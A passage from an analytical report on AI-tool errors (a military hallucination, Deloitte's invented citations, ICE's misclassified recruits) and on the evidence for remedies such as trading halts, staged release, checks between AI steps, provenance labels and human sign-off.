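CNN relied on four unnamed people. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based command that supplied the intelligence, responded to its questions. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that it was unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The accounts don't show how long the report had been circulating or how close the military came to boarding. No public investigation like Cooke's has tested these accounts.

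Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so their reports don't independently confirm it. Some details changed in the retelling. In Schuler's account, two of the four sources described armed personnel preparing to board, while Ynet attributes this to all four. Știrile ProTV's Romanian article *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* cites one source for the claim that such hallucinations had happened before. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* attributes the claim to CNN's "sources".

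Even if CNN's account is right, it doesn't show that AI makes such mistakes more common. In 1993, American officials accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, but inspectors found none on board. As with Amazon's outages, a fair comparison would need error rates for work done with and without AI.

There are some reasons to expect more errors. Știrile ProTV reports that some long-serving intelligence officials say AI has put pressure on analysts to produce and share reports faster. Several sources also thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without questioning them enough. According to Schuler, military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and share no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

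### Two contrasting cases

In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on automated penalties in the welfare system. The report, which cost about A$440,000, cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI tool, and repaid part of its fee. The firm didn't publicly confirm that the tool had made the errors, and said the corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations.

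Deloitte may be right about its findings. If its consultants reached them by examining the welfare system and added the references afterwards, removing a false reference does not change the findings. But readers who check the references to judge the findings need those references to be real. The police likewise included the invented match in a report they wrote after recommending the ban, and the committee concluded that they had selected evidence partly to justify it. An organisation can therefore correct false evidence without changing its conclusion, whether or not that conclusion was sound.

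In the other case, an AI tool classified people instead of writing text. In January 2026, NBC News reported that the American immigration agency ICE had used the tool to find recruits with police experience, who could take a short online course instead of several weeks at an academy. According to the officials NBC quoted, the tool selected many people without such experience, in some cases because their résumés contained the word "officer", as in "compliance officer". ICE then began reviewing résumés by hand and arranging further training.

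People lose track of where a label came from even faster than they do with text. A reader may notice that a paragraph about a recruit's career describes office work, but if they see only the recruit's assignment to the short course, they have no such detail to question. NBC's account came from unnamed officials, and the number of recruits affected is unknown.

### How people found the errors

| Error | Who found it | Basis for the discovery | Time taken |
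|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about Amsterdam | The Sunday Times | Questions to the Dutch police | About six weeks from the first letter |
| Invented match | Not known | Not known | At most 38 days |
| Copilot as its source | Police staff and Cooke's inspectors | An interviewee's account | 80 days until the chief constable's correction |
| Cargo of the Chinese ship | Military officials | The underlying intelligence | Not known, but before any boarding |
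| Deloitte's references | A university researcher | Knowledge of the field | One to two months |
| ICE training assignments | Apparently ICE | Not known | More than a month into a hiring drive |

In the cases where we know how the false statement was found, people found it by comparing it with something outside the document. For example, the researcher who read Deloitte's report was suspicious of a book it attributed to a colleague, because he had never heard of the book and it was outside her field.

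The delays mattered because of what happened in the meantime. Officials checked the ship's cargo before anyone boarded. Deloitte could replace its references, and ICE could still train its recruits, though some may already have started work. Guildford corrected his evidence two months after the match in Birmingham, too late for the fans to attend.

The police case also received far more scrutiny than most documents do. By August, the IOPC alone had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. If the ban had caused no controversy, the invented match might still be in the council's files, where another officer preparing for a Maccabi visit could find it and cite the official police report. Counts of invented citations have the same selection problem.

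It took longer to trace the match to Copilot than to discover that it was false, although at least one person at the force presumably knew from the start how they had searched. A note beside the claim saying that it came from Copilot could have spared MPs and inspectors weeks of questions. The note might not have kept the match out of the report, because the experiments on people who receive AI output don't show that such a label makes them check more carefully.

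## Tests of ways to slow or contain errors

A firm that can't prevent every AI error can still limit the damage from each one. It can slow the tool down, find errors sooner, stop people and software from passing them on, send each output to fewer places or make errors quicker to undo. The table sorts the common remedies by the quantity they mainly change.

| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | Evidence |
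|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause | Output rate, briefly | Tested in the field, in financial markets |
| Staged release, which gives a new version to a few users first | Fan-out | Recommended, with some field cases |
| Automatic rollback to the previous version | Time to undo | Recommended, with some field cases |
| Limit on what one automated step may change | Output rate | Tested in the laboratory, but only alongside other measures |
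| Wait before an irreversible action | Number of actions that need undoing | Recommended |
| Check between AI steps | Pass-through rate | Tested in the laboratory |
| Provenance label | Time to undo | Recommended |
| Human sign-off | Pass-through rate | Human checking tested in the laboratory; sign-off rules in use without published results |

Pauses have the best evidence, because stock exchanges have halted trading thousands of times and keep a record of every order.

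### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. It would therefore sell faster whenever other traders traded more, even if they were doing so because prices were falling.

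By 2:45:28, buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to trade once the price reaches a certain level. In such a chain, each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange didn't execute any. It then reopened trading with an auction, as it does every morning. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to where it had started.

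CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, and buyers might have returned anyway once prices were low enough. But the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and was still selling, so the end of its selling can't explain why the recovery began.

The pause applied only to the E-mini. Many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after a major news event.

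### Whether halts calm a market

From June 2010, American exchanges paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved too fast. In *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2017) compared the 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange up to June 2014 with similar price swings from before the rule. The pauses tended to break the price trend, because traders used them to place orders in the opposite direction. However, prices became more volatile before a pause and for up to 30 minutes afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which makes trading more expensive.

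*Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) also found wider gaps after halts in the European Union in 2016, but lower volatility. Markets often calm down after an extreme move even without a halt, so Hautsch and Horvath's comparison with uninterrupted swings is a harder test.

Halts can also cause a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it and push the price towards the trigger. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) predicts this with a mathematical model and reports that market data support it. China may have had an extreme case in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and a halt for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market reached the first trigger on the first trading day. Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that investors may have rushed to sell for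 fear of being locked in. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices.

*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found the opposite in 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the trigger. Investors may mind a halt of a few minutes less than losing a whole day of trading, but this can't be the full explanation, because Hautsch and Horvath found extra volatility before pauses of only five minutes. The type of trigger may matter too. The model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* predicts milder side effects if halts are triggered by volatility instead of the price level.

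The American stock market fell 7% four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, triggering a 15-minute trading halt each time. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), exchanges and advisers from trading firms, who were assessing their own system, concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' trade association, agrees and finds that traders held back just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, however, thought that prices had fallen faster as they neared the trigger. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found more volatility immediately after trading resumed, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen furthest.

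Overall, halts seem to help stop a one-way price movement, but they make trading rougher for a while. They work because traders have a reason to use the time, since anyone who thinks a share has become too cheap can place an order and hope to profit. If a firm pauses its purchasing agent for five minutes, nobody has a similar reason to open the suppliers' letters, so the firm would have to assign someone to do it. A scheduled pause could also create a magnet effect in an office, if buyers who know the agent will stop at noon push doubtful orders through at 11:30.

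### Staged release and rollback

Suppose the supplier of the summarising tool updates its model, and the new version gets 1% of summaries wrong. The manufacturer could start by giving it 5% of the records, which is 100 a day, and have staff compare each summary with its source. They would have a 63% chance of finding at least one error on the first day and a 99% chance within five days. Over those five days, the new version would make about five errors, compared with 100 if it handled all the work. Checking would take about four hours in total, at 30 seconds per summary. If the new version was better than the old one, the manufacturer would also have waited five days for most of the benefit.

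A trial helps only if it includes the conditions that cause the fault, and Knight Capital's staged installation apparently didn't. Cloudflare rolled out its database update in stages but didn't do the same for the file that the update affected. If it had first tried each new file on a few machines for a minute, probably only those machines would have crashed.

Automatic rollback works for faults that software can recognise, such as a sudden rise in crashes. It won't react to a delivery time given as 12 days instead of 21. It also needs a working old version, which Knight didn't have. Rolling back the tool doesn't remove the wrong figures it has already put in the database.

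Software companies could test these methods properly by comparing similar releases with and without a trial stage. The Knight and Cloudflare cases show how staged release can go wrong, but not how much harm it usually prevents.

### Limits and waiting periods

A limit forces an automated step to stop once it has changed more than a set amount. Guillaumie and colleagues explain that European law requires exchanges to reject orders beyond preset price and volume thresholds, and to be able to halt trading after a large price movement. Enforcing the account's $2 million limit could have stopped Knight almost at once, because its unwanted positions would have passed that limit in about a second if they had grown at an even rate.

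The laboratory evidence is weaker. The best AI agents in the Beer Game had order limits alongside other measures, so it is unclear how much the limits helped.

Choosing the right limit is difficult. Suppose the purchasing system holds back any delivery time that differs from the supplier's previous one by more than 30%. If the previous figure was 21, the system would catch a wrong 12 but not a wrong 17. It would also hold back a correct 12 if the supplier really had become that much faster.

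The limit also affects how often people must deal with held items. Nasdaq's first rule paused a share when its price moved more than 10% from its highest or lowest point in the past five minutes. It produced 400 pauses in nearly three years. The next rule used a 5% range around the five-minute average price and produced 1,113 pauses in about 15 months, roughly six times as many per month. A similar increase in a purchasing department could overwhelm the people who review held orders.

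A waiting period delays an action so that someone can cancel it. A waiting period only for irreversible actions would delay few actions, since these made up 0.8% of agent tool calls by Anthropic's count. However, it would miss reversible changes that together become hard to undo.

The wait also has to be long enough for someone to find the error. If staff normally take 12 days to notice a wrong summary, a two-hour wait will let nearly every wrong order through. The wait would work better if software used it to compare the order with the supplier's letter.

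### Checks between AI steps

In the experiments on agent teams, dividing the work raised failures by 18%. A lead agent that checked the work seems to have removed nearly all of that rise, but on average, teams with a lead agent did no better than a single agent. In the chains of three agents, later agents reduced hallucinations by about a third.

Even an imperfect check can keep errors from multiplying. If the purchasing workflow has a spread factor of 1.5 and a check catches 60% of errors at each handover, the factor falls to 0.6 and the errors die out. But if the checker tends to misread the same letters as the tool and catches only 20%, the factor is 1.2 and the errors keep multiplying.

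A second AI checker is most useful when it has evidence that the first step didn't use. It could reread the supplier's letter, or compare the figure with the supplier's confirmation of an earlier order. Switching to another company's model may help less, because different companies' models often share mistakes. If both models misread an ambiguous date, their agreement will make the wrong figure look more reliable.

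Checkers also raise false alarms. Suppose a checker reads all 2,000 summaries each day, catches 90% of the 20 wrong ones, and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. It would send buyers 117 summaries a day, 99 of them correct, but the buyers can review only 50. They would fall further behind every day and learn that most warnings are false. If the checker wrongly flagged only 1% of the correct summaries, it would send about 38 a day, which the buyers could review. The rate of false alarms can therefore matter more than the share of errors the checker catches.

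### Provenance labels

A provenance label might record which letter a figure came from, which version of the tool produced it and whether anyone has checked it. Its clearest benefit is making errors easier to clean up. In the exposure example, the tool handled 28,000 records in the 14 days before the firm stopped it. Without labels, staff would have to recheck them all, which would take 233 hours at 30 seconds each. If the fault affected only suppliers with a new letter format, and labels let staff pick out the 1,000 records from those suppliers, rechecking would take a little over eight hours.

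These savings are hypothetical, and they depend on the label staying with the figure. Software can keep the two together when it copies a record from one database to another, but a manager who types the figure into a slide will probably leave the label out. Labels are also more likely to help correct errors than to prevent them, since it is unclear whether they make readers check more carefully.

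### Human sign-off

After outages on its shopping site in March 2026, Amazon introduced a rule requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The article summarises the Financial Times' reporting, which is partly disputed, and gives no results for the rule.

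A rule like this could help because a senior engineer may spot mistakes that the author missed, and because needing approval slows down changes. But it might not have prevented the March incident in which an engineer followed an AI tool's inaccurate advice, because it would have applied only if a change based on such advice counts as "AI-assisted".

The rule also depends on senior engineers having enough time. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight other engineers who each propose 44 changes a month, about the average at the software company that set out to double its output. If half the changes are AI-assisted, each senior engineer has about four to review per working day, which takes two hours at 30 minutes each. If all the changes are AI-assisted, it takes four hours.

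If each senior engineer can spare five hours a day, the load has risen from about 42% of capacity to 84%, and under the queue model the average wait would be about seven times as long. At the company that doubled its output, reviewers under growing pressure approved more changes without comment. If Amazon's engineers do the same, the rule will still delay changes but catch fewer errors.

Engineers could also avoid the wait by not mentioning that they used AI. Nothing suggests that Amazon's engineers have done this, but any rule that applies only to declared AI use gives people a reason not to declare it. Amazon could test the rule by comparing incident rates for similar changes made with and without AI, before and after the rule took effect, and by recording how long reviewers spent on each change.

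Requiring sign-off can also shift blame without making errors less dangerous. Kroll and colleagues argue that many current approaches to AI safety end up passing responsibility to front-line developers or customers. A senior engineer who approves 40 changes a week will be on record as having approved every mistake among them, even if the underlying problem is that one bad change can take down the whole shop.

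### Safeguards that interfere with one another

Perrow's objection that safeguards add complexity applies to these remedies too. When a share's main exchange halts trading, other exchanges may stay open. Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading there also largely stops while investors wait for the main exchange to set a price, an effect they call a "hidden" halt.

The American exchanges found another problem in 2019, while preparing to test what would happen after a halt that lasted for the rest of the day. One of the systems that distribute market data rejected trade reports from a share's main exchange during a halt, when there should be no trades, but it also treated closing prices as trade reports. After a 20% fall in the market, it would therefore have rejected the official closing prices of many shares. The exchanges corrected this in March 2020, the month of the four halts.

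That example is good evidence for Perrow's objection, but it also shows that people can find such problems before they cause harm. The MWCB Working Group recommended that the most important trading firms take part in at least one test of the halts every year. A manufacturer could similarly practise switching off its purchasing agent and ordering by hand. This would take some time and perhaps delay a few orders.

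Kroll and colleagues are more sceptical of adding checks. They describe some auditing and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", because organisations do them without considering how they lead to safe outcomes. They would rather remove the hazard from the design. In the purchasing workflow, suppliers could enter delivery times in a form, so no tool would have to extract them from a letter. Some suppliers would mistype the number or refuse to use the form, but the firm would no longer need that AI step or the checks on it.

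### The cost of slowing down

Slowing a tool down mostly removes correct output. If the manufacturer cuts the tool's output from 2,000 summaries a day to 1,000, the tool produces 140 wrong summaries over 14 days instead of 280, but it also produces 13,860 fewer correct ones. The slowdown is worthwhile only if a wrong summary does at least 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good. That may be true of orders for an expensive part, but probably not of routine price lists.

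Earlier detection is often a better option. If the firm finds the fault in 6 days instead of 12, it avoids 120 errors without slowing the tool, though someone has to do the extra checking.

Slowing a process can also delay repairs. A rule that holds every database change for 24 hours would keep a wrong delivery time in use for a day after someone corrected it. The firm could exempt corrections, but corrections can be wrong too, as Knight's was.

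Automation can also speed up the response to an error. In March 2020 the stock exchanges halted automatically, but staff at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to halt related futures by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. They were about a minute late each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during the delays. Cloudflare's outage could have been much shorter if software had gone back to the last working file whenever a new one failed.

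Stopping an agent is easier to automate than repairing its errors. A program can stop the purchasing agent after an unusual number of orders without identifying the cause, whereas an agent that tries to fix the problem has to identify it. If the program stops the purchasing agent unnecessarily, the buyers may have to place an afternoon's orders by hand.
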